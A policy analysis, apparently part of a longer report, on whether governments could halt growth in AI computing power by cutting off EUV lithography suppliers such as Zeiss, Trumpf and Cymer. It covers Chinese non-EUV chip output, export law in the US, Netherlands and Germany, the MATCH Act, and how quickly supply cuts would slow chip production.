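SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. Its newest process in mass production is N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports a teardown confirming that SMIC used this process to make the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. N+3 fits more transistors into the same area than SMIC's earlier processes, but TechInsights' Rajesh Krishnamurthy called it "substantially less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million.

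SMIC does not disclose its yield, the share of chips that work. *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* (Tom's Hardware) relays claims in the Financial Times that SMIC charges 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC and that its 7-nanometre yield is less than a third of TSMC's. If both claims apply to the same wafers, each working chip would cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC (1.45 × 3 ≈ 4.4). For 5 nanometres, Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20 percent.

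Yield also depends on the size of the chip, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, then:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work, compared with 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre chips. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, joins two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, and the company can test the pieces first and pair only good ones. This yields nearly three times as much working silicon per wafer as making single 800-square-millimetre chips. *The $100 Billion Question*, by TechInsights, similarly argues that small pieces and advanced packaging could give Chinese chipmakers reasonable yields and large volumes.

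Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia's output for the year comes to about 23 million H100 equivalents, so Huawei's is under 4 percent of that, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. These figures compare the chips' specifications, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice. Some of the 1.5 million chips also use up a stock of foreign parts. About 430,000 are an older model, the Ascend 910C, for which Huawei had relied heavily on silicon from TSMC that it obtained despite export controls. TSMC's 7-nanometre process didn't need EUV either.

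Estimates of how many wafers Chinese factories can process differ by more than a factor of two. All of these count wafers per month at 7 nanometres or below:

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* | 45,000 (SMIC, year end) | 60,000 | 80,000 in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley, in *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* | 22,000 | 42,000 | |
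| Nikkei, in Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) | | under 20,000 in February | target of 100,000 in one to two years |

SMIC's wafer supply is not what limits Huawei's chip production, so the uncertainty matters less than it seems. A wafer holds about 140 pieces of 400 square millimetres. At a 35 percent yield about 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Making the roughly one million Ascend 950s that Epoch expects in 2026 would take about 3,600 wafers a month. At a 20 percent yield it would take about 6,200, still well below even the lowest estimate of SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend pieces with only a small part of its capacity.

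The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. China makes little of it so far, and controls restrict imports. If memory were not a limit, 42,000 wafers a month at 25 chips each would give 12.6 million Ascend chips a year. Each performs about half as well as an H100, so the total would be about 6 million H100 equivalents, or a quarter of Nvidia's output. To reach that total, SMIC would have to stop making phone chips and turn away other AI customers such as Cambricon, which wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

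### A loophole or a dead end?

Fedasiuk and Torres regard DUV immersion as the critical gap in the export controls. They calculate that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2024, and that these machines alone could process several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. SMIC's output is far smaller, which suggests that scanners are not limiting it. They conclude that China's existing machines can almost certainly print the 1.6 million pieces of logic silicon that Huawei wants in 2026.

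Zeiss's Frank Rohmund is less optimistic about this route, according to his comments to the trade paper DigiTimes, reported in *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026). He expects China's commercial production to stay at 7 nanometres without EUV. He accepts that DUV machines can reach 5 nanometres, but with complex manufacturing, low yields and high costs that only large state subsidies could cover.

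Both views can be right, because Rohmund is talking about commercial viability, while Fedasiuk and Torres are worried about a government that will pay for production even if it is unprofitable. Their interests also differ, since Zeiss would lose sales under the tighter DUV controls that Fedasiuk and Torres want.

Rohmund's test is a poor guide to a freeze because a freeze would change the economics. If AI chips became scarce, buyers would pay more for weak ones, and a process that loses money today might turn a profit. Something like this is already happening in China, where export controls keep out the best foreign chips. The price of the Ascend 950PR reportedly rose by about 20 percent after demand jumped in spring 2026, and Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough chips (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). SMIC's third-quarter net profit more than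 doubled to $428 million (The Standard, *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*), though that figure covers the whole company and not just its advanced chips.

The route does have a technical limit. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at a 5-to-7-nanometre level until at least 2030, while TSMC's processes stay about twice as dense. To increase density, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in its Ascend chips from 2030, and it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Stacking makes the yield problem worse, because both layers have to work.

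### How far Zeiss, Cymer and Trumpf reach

Of the three suppliers, Zeiss has the most influence over DUV, because its lenses are in all of ASML's scanners and ASML accounts for about 90 percent of immersion scanner shipments. An order to Zeiss could therefore stop most new immersion scanners as well as all EUV ones.

Cymer makes the argon fluoride lasers that produce 193-nanometre light for DUV scanners. These lasers excite a gas directly and use no tin, so they are much simpler than an EUV source. Cymer has a strong rival in Gigaphoton, which mainly makes lasers of this kind. Ordering Cymer to stop supplying lasers would hurt ASML until Gigaphoton could raise its output, but it would not stop immersion lithography.

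DUV scanners don't use Trumpf's drive laser. Trumpf's radio-frequency generators power some etching machines, and multi-patterning needs more etching, but other companies also sell such generators.

### Who else could supply immersion scanners

Nikon is the only other established maker of immersion scanners. SemiAnalysis judged that its machines, like ASML's, could print a 28-nanometre pitch with quadruple patterning. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), who writes anonymously and claims 30 years as a lithography engineer, rates Nikon's immersion scanners as highly as ASML's but says Nikon can't get them into advanced factories. Chipmakers have built their processes around ASML's machines and have little reason to switch. An order to Zeiss that cut off the supply of those machines would give them a reason, so a DUV control that left out Japan would gradually become less effective.

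Canon sells older kinds of DUV scanner but no immersion machines. SemiAnalysis calculated that the best krypton fluoride scanners, which use 248-nanometre light, could use quadruple patterning to print the 64-nanometre pitch of TSMC's 16-nanometre process. That pitch is too coarse for a competitive AI chip.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main scanner maker, claims that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90 percent of the key components in its lithography systems, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). It also says its scanners have processed more than 10 million wafers in Chinese factories, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper. The platform SMEE exhibited in November was a dry machine, not an immersion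 one. Dry machines could still be of some use for advanced chips, because by SemiAnalysis's arithmetic a dry argon fluoride scanner with an aperture of 0.93 could print a 40-nanometre pitch in quadruple patterning, at the same k1 as an immersion scanner printing a 28-nanometre pitch. It is unknown whether SMEE's machines align their exposures well enough for this.

China's immersion scanners are less advanced than ASML's. SMIC has been testing a domestic one designed for 28-nanometre chips and hopes to use it for 7-nanometre chips. @lithos_graphein dismisses forecasts that China will make advanced immersion scanners by 2030, arguing that no newcomer can break into the market while Chinese factories can still buy some of ASML's. China makes very few DUV scanners, which supports this pessimism for now.

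The lithography machines China already has matter more than new ones. @lithos_graphein estimates that the country has about 350 advanced immersion scanners. Assuming, as a rough guess, that an advanced wafer takes 50 immersion exposures, making 42,000 wafers a month would require only 10 scanners at full speed, or about 20 at half speed. A ban on sales could not affect the scanners already in China, but ending their maintenance, as some members of the US Congress propose, might.

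### How much would leak

If governments stopped only EUV parts, China could still make AI chips, but its output would be small for the next few years. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing output at 80 percent, which implies about 1.1 million H100 equivalents for the whole country in 2026, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output. China's stockpile of foreign memory is running out, but Epoch expects domestic memory alone to support about a million H100 equivalents a year from Huawei by 2028. Production at that level would add roughly as much AI computing each year as China now owns, by the estimate of ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria.

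China's output of AI chips made without EUV could become large by 2030. In a scenario that Epoch calls optimistic, Chinese factories make 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year. That is half to three-quarters of what Nvidia will make in 2026, and a freeze could hardly work with that much production outside it. Memory factories also use immersion scanners, so an order covering Zeiss's DUV optics would probably slow this expansion more than it would slow SMIC's current output.

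Under a general freeze, chipmakers outside China could also make advanced chips without EUV. TSMC, Samsung and Intel own large numbers of immersion scanners and could buy more, and TSMC has already made 7-nanometre chips without EUV at far better yields than SMIC's. Each wafer would provide less computing power. The Ascend 950 needs about as much silicon as an H100 for half the performance, and Nvidia's B300 delivers nearly seven times the Ascend's performance from roughly twice the silicon, partly because of better design. Even at a third of the computing power per wafer, a chipmaker facing a shortage would have good reason to build DUV factories. Stopping EUV parts alone would therefore slow the growth of AI computing power, but halting it would also require control over Zeiss's DUV lenses, Nikon's scanners and the immersion machines already in use.

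## Which governments can order these suppliers to stop?

The United States can stop Cymer's deliveries to ASML under its existing export laws. Germany could probably stop deliveries from Zeiss and Trumpf, but only with an unusual order, because their mirrors and lasers go to the Netherlands and ordinary export licences don't apply to trade inside the European Union. The Netherlands can refuse export licences for many of ASML's scanners, but not all. All of these laws were written for purposes other than a compute freeze.

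### Owners and contracts

A government's power over a factory depends on where the factory is, regardless of who owns it. Ownership and contracts determine who loses money when the factory stops, and therefore who will press the government to back down.

ASML has owned Cymer since 2013, so ASML would bear the whole loss from an American order to Cymer. The Leibinger family owns Trumpf, which also sells cutting machines and lasers to metalworking firms around the world, so it could survive without its EUV business.

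Zeiss has much closer ties to ASML. In June 2017 ASML bought 24.9 percent of the holding company for Carl Zeiss SMT, Zeiss's semiconductor division, for €1 billion. That is just under the 25 percent that usually lets a shareholder block major decisions in a German company. The Zeiss group owns the rest and is itself wholly owned by a foundation, so ASML can't easily buy control.

ASML buys all its optical columns from Zeiss SMT and accounts for most of Zeiss SMT's sales. *ASML FY2025 Annual Report Deep Dive* (Jason, 2026), a summary written with AI tools, describes the arrangement as exclusive and puts ASML's purchases at €4.4 billion in 2025, up from €3.9 billion the year before. Zeiss SMT's total sales were €4.99 billion, so ASML's share was about 88 percent, though the two figures cover slightly different twelve-month periods.

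ASML also finances Zeiss's expansion. At the end of 2025, ASML's loans and advance payments came to €3.1 billion, more than half of Zeiss SMT's total liabilities. An order stopping all deliveries to ASML would take away seven-eighths of Zeiss SMT's sales while it still owed ASML that money. The German government would probably have to compensate the company or risk losing the workforce that makes it worth controlling. An order covering only EUV optics would cost less, because Zeiss could still sell lenses for DUV scanners.

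### The law at each border

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence to send anything on its list, which includes EUV scanners, out of the EU. National authorities decide on the licences. In the Netherlands, the foreign ministry sets the policy and a customs office issues the licences. In Germany, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) handles licensing under the economy ministry.

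The Dutch government could use this system to refuse scanners to Taiwan and South Korea. The regulation requires authorities to consider security, foreign policy and their treaty obligations, so a treaty on a compute freeze would give ministers good grounds for refusing.

Scanners for the United States and Japan are harder to stop. An EU-wide general licence lets exporters send most listed goods to those two countries and a few other close partners. To hold back a scanner bound for Arizona, a Dutch minister would need the EU to change that licence or would need another legal basis. Intel also makes chips with EUV in Ireland, and a scanner sent there needs no export licence because it stays in the EU.

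American law is simpler. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods leaving the United States, including those Cymer ships to its parent, ASML. BIS can impose a new licence requirement quickly, either by publishing a rule or by writing to one company. Congress has exempted most of these decisions from ordinary court review. An American order to Cymer could therefore take effect within days, and ASML would have little chance of overturning it in court.

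The three suppliers and ASML compare as follows:

| Company | Usual delivery | Who could stop it | Does existing export licensing cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymer | San Diego to the Netherlands | BIS | Yes |
| Zeiss | Oberkochen to the Netherlands | German economy ministry | No |
| Trumpf | Ditzingen, near Stuttgart, to the Netherlands | German economy ministry | No |
| ASML | Netherlands to chip factories | Dutch foreign ministry | Yes for Taiwan and South Korea, no for Ireland |

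The United States also has some leverage over Trumpf, because Access Laser, which makes Trumpf's seed lasers, is near Seattle. Seed lasers shipped from there to Germany are American exports. But they are small, and Trumpf has strong reason to learn to make them in Germany if it expects the United States to restrict these exports.

### Deliveries inside the European Union

An export control aims to keep goods from an outsider, while a freeze aims to stop production everywhere. The difference is largest for Zeiss and Trumpf, because their customer is a company in a friendly neighbouring country and EU law exists partly to stop governments from interfering with that kind of trade.

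The dual-use regulation allows licence requirements for some transfers between member states. One requirement covers the most sensitive goods, such as certain nuclear and missile items, but not lithography parts. A government can also require a licence if it knows that the goods will later leave the EU without being processed first. That rule doesn't apply to Zeiss's mirrors or Trumpf's lasers, because ASML builds them into a much larger machine.

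Germany would have to use its own Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which lets the government restrict dealings with other countries, including EU members, to protect essential security interests or prevent serious harm to foreign relations. The economy ministry can also issue an emergency order to a single company, with the agreement of the foreign and finance ministries. The order lapses after six months unless the government replaces it with a formal regulation.

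Germany's order would then have to survive a challenge under EU law. The EU treaties forbid member states to restrict exports to one another, with an exception for public security. Courts read that exception narrowly and ask whether a milder measure would have worked. The European Commission or ASML could argue that Germany had no security reason to withhold mirrors from a Dutch company that had bought them for decades. Germany's position would be stronger if it were carrying out an international treaty than if it acted alone.

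A new law would be more secure than an emergency order. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model because countries that joined it passed laws that restrict making and transferring certain chemicals at home as well as exporting them. A freeze treaty could require the same for EUV optics and light sources. Such laws would also cover parts that Cymer sends from San Diego to a chip factory in Arizona, which American export rules don't.

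The EU could instead adopt one rule for all its members. That would remove the legal problem of a ban on trade between two of them, but it would replace separate German and Dutch decisions with a single one. A ban adopted as a sanction would probably expire unless all the member governments agreed to renew it. Any one of them could then end the freeze by refusing, which might make this the easiest form of European control to end, although it is legally the strongest.

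### American law outside America

The United States has been involved in EUV for longer than ASML has. After the Department of Energy stopped funding its own programme, Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium in 1997 that paid three national laboratories to continue the work under a cooperative research agreement. ASML needed the American government's approval to join, and got it in 1999 after promising to do research in the United States and buy American parts. This history helps explain why the technology in ASML's scanners is partly American. Washington now has two broader rules, so it no longer needs the old agreement.

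The United States claims the right to license the export of a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. The foreign direct product rule also extends American jurisdiction to products made abroad with American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on American equipment. Some versions of this rule cover a machine because it contains chips made that way. Such a version could probably cover a complete optical column, which has sensors and motors with electronics to run them, but not a bare mirror, which contains no chips.

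The United States has already used the foreign direct product rule to make a company as important as Zeiss comply. In 2020 it used the rule to bar foreign chipmakers from supplying Huawei without a licence. TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, but it stopped supplying Huawei without the Taiwanese government having to order it to. It could not run its factories without American equipment, and losing that equipment would have cost it more than losing Huawei.

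European companies would probably obey for similar reasons. EU law forbids them to comply with certain foreign measures, including American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. But most large European firms left Iran after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, because they valued American customers and banks more than their business there. Zeiss and Trumpf both do business in the United States, and their main EUV customer depends on a factory in San Diego.

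American officials could therefore stop parts from leaving Germany without the German government's help. However, the current rules target China and particular Chinese companies. Blocking deliveries from Germany to the Netherlands would require a new rule, which Germany would have good reason to treat as a hostile act.

### How the Netherlands came to withhold EUV from China

The only precedent for withholding EUV is the Dutch ban on sales to China, which Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* dates to 2019. The Dutch government made the legal decision, at the urging of the United States.

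According to a January 2020 Reuters report, the Dutch government gave ASML a licence in 2018 to sell an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer. American officials then looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but American parts made up less than 25 percent of the scanner's value, which was too little to give them that power. They tried to persuade the Dutch government instead, and held several rounds of talks with Dutch officials. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology. Shortly afterwards the Dutch government let the licence lapse.

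American pressure later grew more forceful. The Dutch government required licences for its best DUV immersion machines in 2023, a year after the United States introduced sweeping chip controls. In October 2023 the United States dropped the 25 percent threshold to zero for some older immersion scanners bound for advanced Chinese factories, so ASML needed American permission to ship machines built in the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government chose to require its own licences for those models, which kept them under control but returned the decision to The Hague.

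The ban on EUV sales has lasted seven years, through several Dutch cabinets and both American parties in the White House. That is a respectable record for an export control, but it is weak evidence that a freeze would last. ASML lost only a small number of sales to the ban, and it could sell every EUV scanner it made to other customers. A freeze would stop those sales too. The United States also wanted the ban throughout, so the ban doesn't show whether the Netherlands would withhold scanners against American wishes.

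### Congress turns to components

American policymakers have since turned their attention from whole machines to their parts. In November 2025, a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools and their subcomponents. A Chinese toolmaker that can't buy a finished machine may still be able to buy the parts that are hardest to make from American, Japanese or European companies. Congress had also grown impatient. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Biden administration updated its chip controls every year from October 2022, but that they had not changed substantially since December 2024.

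AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) reports that members of the US House introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 and that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. The bill's stated purpose covers chipmaking equipment "and components therefor". The version described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* would ban sales of DUV lithography systems to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies in the law.

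The Senate version of the bill would first give allies 150 days to adopt similar controls, with an extension of up to 90 more (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the president signed it in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, or late August with the full extension. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on foreign manufacturers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says this would extend American jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology.

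The text on components is more relevant to Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer. A committee version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require federal agencies to identify "key chokepoint" equipment within 90 days and then every year for five years. An amendment filed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists possible chokepoint components, including optics, lasers, deep-ultraviolet light sources and certain radio-frequency power generators, and each of the three suppliers makes something on that list.

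Under the amendment, agencies would also decide how to establish that no "country of concern" makes comparable equipment in high volume. That is closely related to how long replication would take. A list that officials revised every year would help anyone planning a freeze by showing which parts still had no substitute. However, the June text is only a proposal and may not be in the final law.

By early December 2026 the MATCH Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. In July the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) had reported that the Act might enter the Senate's version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, then gave the last approval needed to include it in the final bill. Congress still had to publish and pass that bill, as it has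 every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the Act so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which earlier versions would have barred outright. Scanners need regular servicing to keep running, so the power to refuse permission also matters for a freeze.

Supporters and opponents of the bill argue mostly about China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, says the bill would close critical gaps and help preserve America's lead in AI computing power. The bill would also let factories in China under American or allied control keep buying equipment. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has repeated the company's warning that restrictions speed up Chinese copying, and that Zeiss says they would place a disproportionate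 burden on European companies. Dassen's warning gets some support from an estimate by the broker Bernstein, reported in Hindustan Times, that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

The act would give the government an official list of critical components and a tested way to impose controls on foreign companies, both of which would be useful for a freeze. But CNAS and the act's other backers want it to keep the United States ahead, and a general freeze would stop American computing power from growing too. A president could use the act's methods to impose a freeze, but would probably not have these backers' support.

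### Does a German veto make a freeze last longer?

If several governments can each stop EUV scanners, a freeze survives as long as one of them still wants it. Suppose the Dutch and German governments each have an 80 percent chance of holding firm, and that their choices are independent. Both give in only 4 percent of the time:

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96

The freeze then has a 96 percent chance of surviving. If the two governments always make the same choice, the second veto adds nothing and the chance stays at 80 percent. The cases in between depend on one number, the chance that Berlin would hold after The Hague had given in:

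chance that the freeze survives = 0.8 + 0.2 × chance that Berlin holds alone

| Chance that Berlin holds alone | Chance that the freeze survives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% (independent choices) | 96% |

The difference grows over time. If each government has an 80 percent chance of holding for one more year, a freeze backed by one government lasts five years on average. Adding a second, independent government would extend the average to about seven years, but it would stay at five if the two always moved together.

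Berlin could plausibly keep a stop order in place without the Dutch, because Germany has much less to lose than the Netherlands. ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion equal nearly 3 percent of Dutch economic output, while Zeiss SMT's sales equal about 0.1 percent of Germany's. Sales overstate what a company adds to an economy, but the gap is too large for that to change the comparison. ASML also paid about €1.15 billion in income tax in the Netherlands that year. A Dutch government might give in to pressure that a German one could ignore, and the two countries hold elections at different times.

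But most of what would make The Hague give in would also push Berlin to. Both governments face the same European courts and the same pressure from Washington and from countries that need chips. Zeiss has every reason to ask Berlin for whatever ASML asks of The Hague. Once the Dutch had given in, Germany would be the only country blocking the world's supply of advanced scanners, and it would face the anger alone. It would also be relying on the legally doubtful ban on deliveries to another EU member, so it could lose in court even if its government held firm.

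The dispute over the MATCH Act is the best recent evidence of how the German and Dutch governments behave. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands when it objected to the act at a meeting of EU trade ministers at the end of November, according to Xinhua's account of a POLITICO report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The countries were defending their companies' sales, so their unity doesn't prove that they would also support a freeze together. It does suggest that the same interests would influence both Berlin and The Hague. German and Dutch rules are also converging, since the EU adopted some of the Dutch controls for all its members in November 2025, according to Jason.

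A chance of about one in four that Germany would maintain the freeze alone seems generous but possible, and it would give the freeze about an 85 percent chance of lasting. The German veto adds a little durability, but far less than the calculation that treats governments as independent suggests.

The US government is more independent of the Dutch government than the German government is. It has openly fought the Dutch over the MATCH Act, and Zhang reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that he aimed to stop the act from passing. If the Dutch gave in to pressure from their own industry, the United States could still protect a freeze by withholding Cymer's sources and using the foreign direct product rule against Zeiss and Trumpf.

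Europe is much less likely to be able to protect a freeze if Washington changes its mind. American chipmakers and AI companies would want scanners, and their government could use the same pressure to restart deliveries that it used to stop one in 2019. European governments have resisted American demands to sell less to China, but they have not withheld EUV scanners from a buyer that Washington wanted to have them. The 80 percent is also too high for the United States itself, given why its officials favour strict controls.

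A freeze that relies on any of these companies would probably last about as long as American support for it. While Washington backed the freeze, it could make Cymer, ASML and probably the German firms comply. If Washington withdrew its support, the Dutch and German governments would have to defy it together to keep the freeze going, and to stop Zeiss and Trumpf they would have to use laws that neither government has ever used for this purpose.

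## How soon would a supply cut slow chip production?

If the suppliers stopped shipping parts for new EUV scanners, AI chip output would keep rising for about a year and then level off. If they stopped shipping spare parts, output would fall, but probably over a year or more, because chip factories hold stocks and the main part that wears out fails gradually. A cut at ASML would take effect sooner in nearly every case, and the fastest step would be to withdraw the ASML engineers who keep the scanners running.

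### From the supplier's gate to a finished chip

In 2026 ASML told officials in Washington that 314 EUV scanners were in use worldwide and that customers had retired another 26, as Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. ASML plans to build about 65 Low-NA scanners in 2026, so stopping new machines would keep the number in use from growing by about a fifth a year (65 / 314 ≈ 21 percent).

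Capacity grows faster than the number of machines because newer scanners process more wafers an hour. ASML's *Strategic report* lists 230 wafers an hour for the current Low-NA model and 160 for its predecessor. If the average installed scanner runs at the older speed, 65 new ones increase the fleet's capacity by about 30 percent.

Suppose Germany stops Zeiss from delivering optical columns. Three delays come before the world has fewer AI chips than it would have had:

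- Assembly, about 5 months. ASML takes around 22 weeks to build a scanner, according to Tom's Hardware, and it can finish those that already have their optics.
- Installation, perhaps 5 months. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, describes this stage in the podcast *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. ASML takes each finished scanner apart, flies it to the customer in pieces, then reassembles and tests it. He says the process takes many months, and five is an assumption.
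- Chipmaking, about 3 months. This is also an assumption, for the time a wafer needs to pass through a leading-edge factory and for the packaging of the chips.

A supply cut at Zeiss would take about 13 months in total to slow chip production. An order that stopped ASML from shipping scanners would take about 8 months, because it would skip the assembly stage. ASML could therefore ship about 27 more scanners after a cut at Zeiss than after an order against ASML itself (65 scanners a year × 22 weeks / 52).

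Zeiss's figures suggest a pipeline of similar length. If Zeiss kept shipping Low-NA optics at the rate it did until 2024, it had delivered about 380 sets by mid-2026. ASML's customers had received about 340 scanners by then, including retired ones. The other 40 sets, equal to about seven months of ASML's output, were presumably in scanners that ASML was building, shipping or installing.

ASML wants to shorten its build time to 15 or 16 weeks. The effects of a Zeiss cut would then arrive more than a month sooner, but ASML could still finish almost as many scanners after the cut, because it also plans to build 30 percent more of them in 2027. At 84 scanners a year and 15.5 weeks each, about 25 would be in assembly when the cut began.

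The table starts from 314 scanners and adds ASML's planned output for 2026 and 2027, plus the further 30 percent ASML is considering for 2028. It excludes retirements and scanners already on their way to customers.

| | No cut | Cut at ASML | Cut at Zeiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 314 | 314 | 314 |
| After one year | 379 | 314 | 341 |
| After two years | 463 | 314 | 341 |
| After three years | 573 | 314 | 341 |

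If Zeiss stopped supplying parts, the world would have 10 percent fewer scanners after one year than it otherwise would, and 40 percent fewer after three. A freeze on new machines that lasted only a year would achieve little.

### Lasers and sources

A cut in Trumpf's drive lasers would slow chip production on much the same timetable, since each scanner needs one. But Trumpf can add production lines, so with some warning ASML could build up a stock of lasers and delay the effect. It could not easily stockpile optical columns, because Zeiss's capacity already limits ASML's output.

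Trumpf also installs the lasers in the chip factories. Martin Sauter, who heads the company's service for these lasers, says in Schilling's interview *The reliability of our products is key* that installation is one of its engineers' main tasks. An order that covered this work as well as the hardware could hold up scanners that had already left ASML, and might take effect sooner than a cut at ASML. But ASML's staff already do most of the servicing and might learn to do the installation too.

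Cutting off new sources from Cymer would probably take longer to slow chip production than a cut at either of the other two suppliers. American export rules can stop shipments from San Diego within days, but ASML owns Cymer and could move sources and parts to the Netherlands as soon as it expected an export ban.

The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC responded to warning of a cut by stockpiling enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Chipmakers could not hoard EUV scanners in this way, because ASML has sold almost all of its 2027 Low-NA output and customers already want to secure orders for 2030, as Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*. But they could hoard spare parts, which are smaller and cheaper.

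### How many AI chips the existing fleet could make

Patel's podcast provides a method for estimating what the fleet could produce if it stopped growing. He starts with a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubin, Nvidia's newest AI chip. That takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV scanner about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and the other logic bring the total to about 2 million. He assumes that a scanner handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. For the whole fleet this gives:

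- One scanner: 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year
- 314 scanners: about 186 million passes a year
- AI capacity: 186 million / 2 million ≈ 93 gigawatts a year
- Chips: 93 × 330,000 ≈ 31 million Rubin chips a year

The last step assumes that each chip uses 3 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. As a rough cross-check, *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026), from the little-known site Live in the Future, calculates that 20 extra scanners could make 3 to 5 million large pieces of AI silicon a year. Each Rubin chip uses two such pieces, so at that rate 314 scanners would make 24 to 39 million chips a year.

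These totals are upper limits, because much of the fleet makes chips for other products. Patel estimates the data-centre capacity added in America in 2026 at about 20 gigawatts. By his ratio, making the chips for that capacity takes about 70 scanners, or 22 percent of the fleet.

Scanner speed is the least certain number. ASML's 230 wafers an hour is three times Patel's figure, partly because ASML rates its machines at a modest dose of light and chipmakers often use more. Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, argues for a speed even lower than Patel's. He starts from a March 2026 filing in which the Korean memory maker SK hynix ordered about $8 billion of EUV equipment, or roughly 40 scanners. He assumes that 20 of them will add 100,000 memory wafers a month, with five EUV layers each. Each scanner would then expose 25,000 wafers a month, or about 43 an hour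 if it runs 80 percent of the time. This estimate is too low if SK hynix bought more scanners than it needed, and a company that expects years of shortage has good reason to buy early.

| Assumption | AI capacity per year | Rubin chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet makes AI chips, 75 wafers an hour | 93 GW | 31 million |
| Whole fleet makes AI chips, 50 wafers an hour | 62 GW | 20 million |
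| AI share stays at about 70 scanners | 20 GW | 7 million |

Even at the lowest figure, a halt to new scanners would leave the world making 7 million Rubin chips a year. Patel puts Rubin's speed at about five times that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so those chips would equal roughly 33 million H100s. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimates that the whole United States now has about that much AI computing power.

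The stock of AI chips would also shrink slowly. Patel reports that some AI laboratories have signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, more than the roughly $1.40 an hour the chips cost to run over five years. Owners would have even more reason to keep old chips running if new ones became scarce.

Patel doubts that AI can take much more capacity from phones and PCs, because he thinks chipmakers have already shifted nearly all they can. His ratio suggests that most EUV scanners still make chips for other uses, but some of them are in memory factories and can't easily switch to processors. Factory space and memory may limit AI chip production before scanners do. Patel expects ASML's output to become the main limit only in 2028 or 2029, so a halt to new scanners might have little effect on AI chip production before then.

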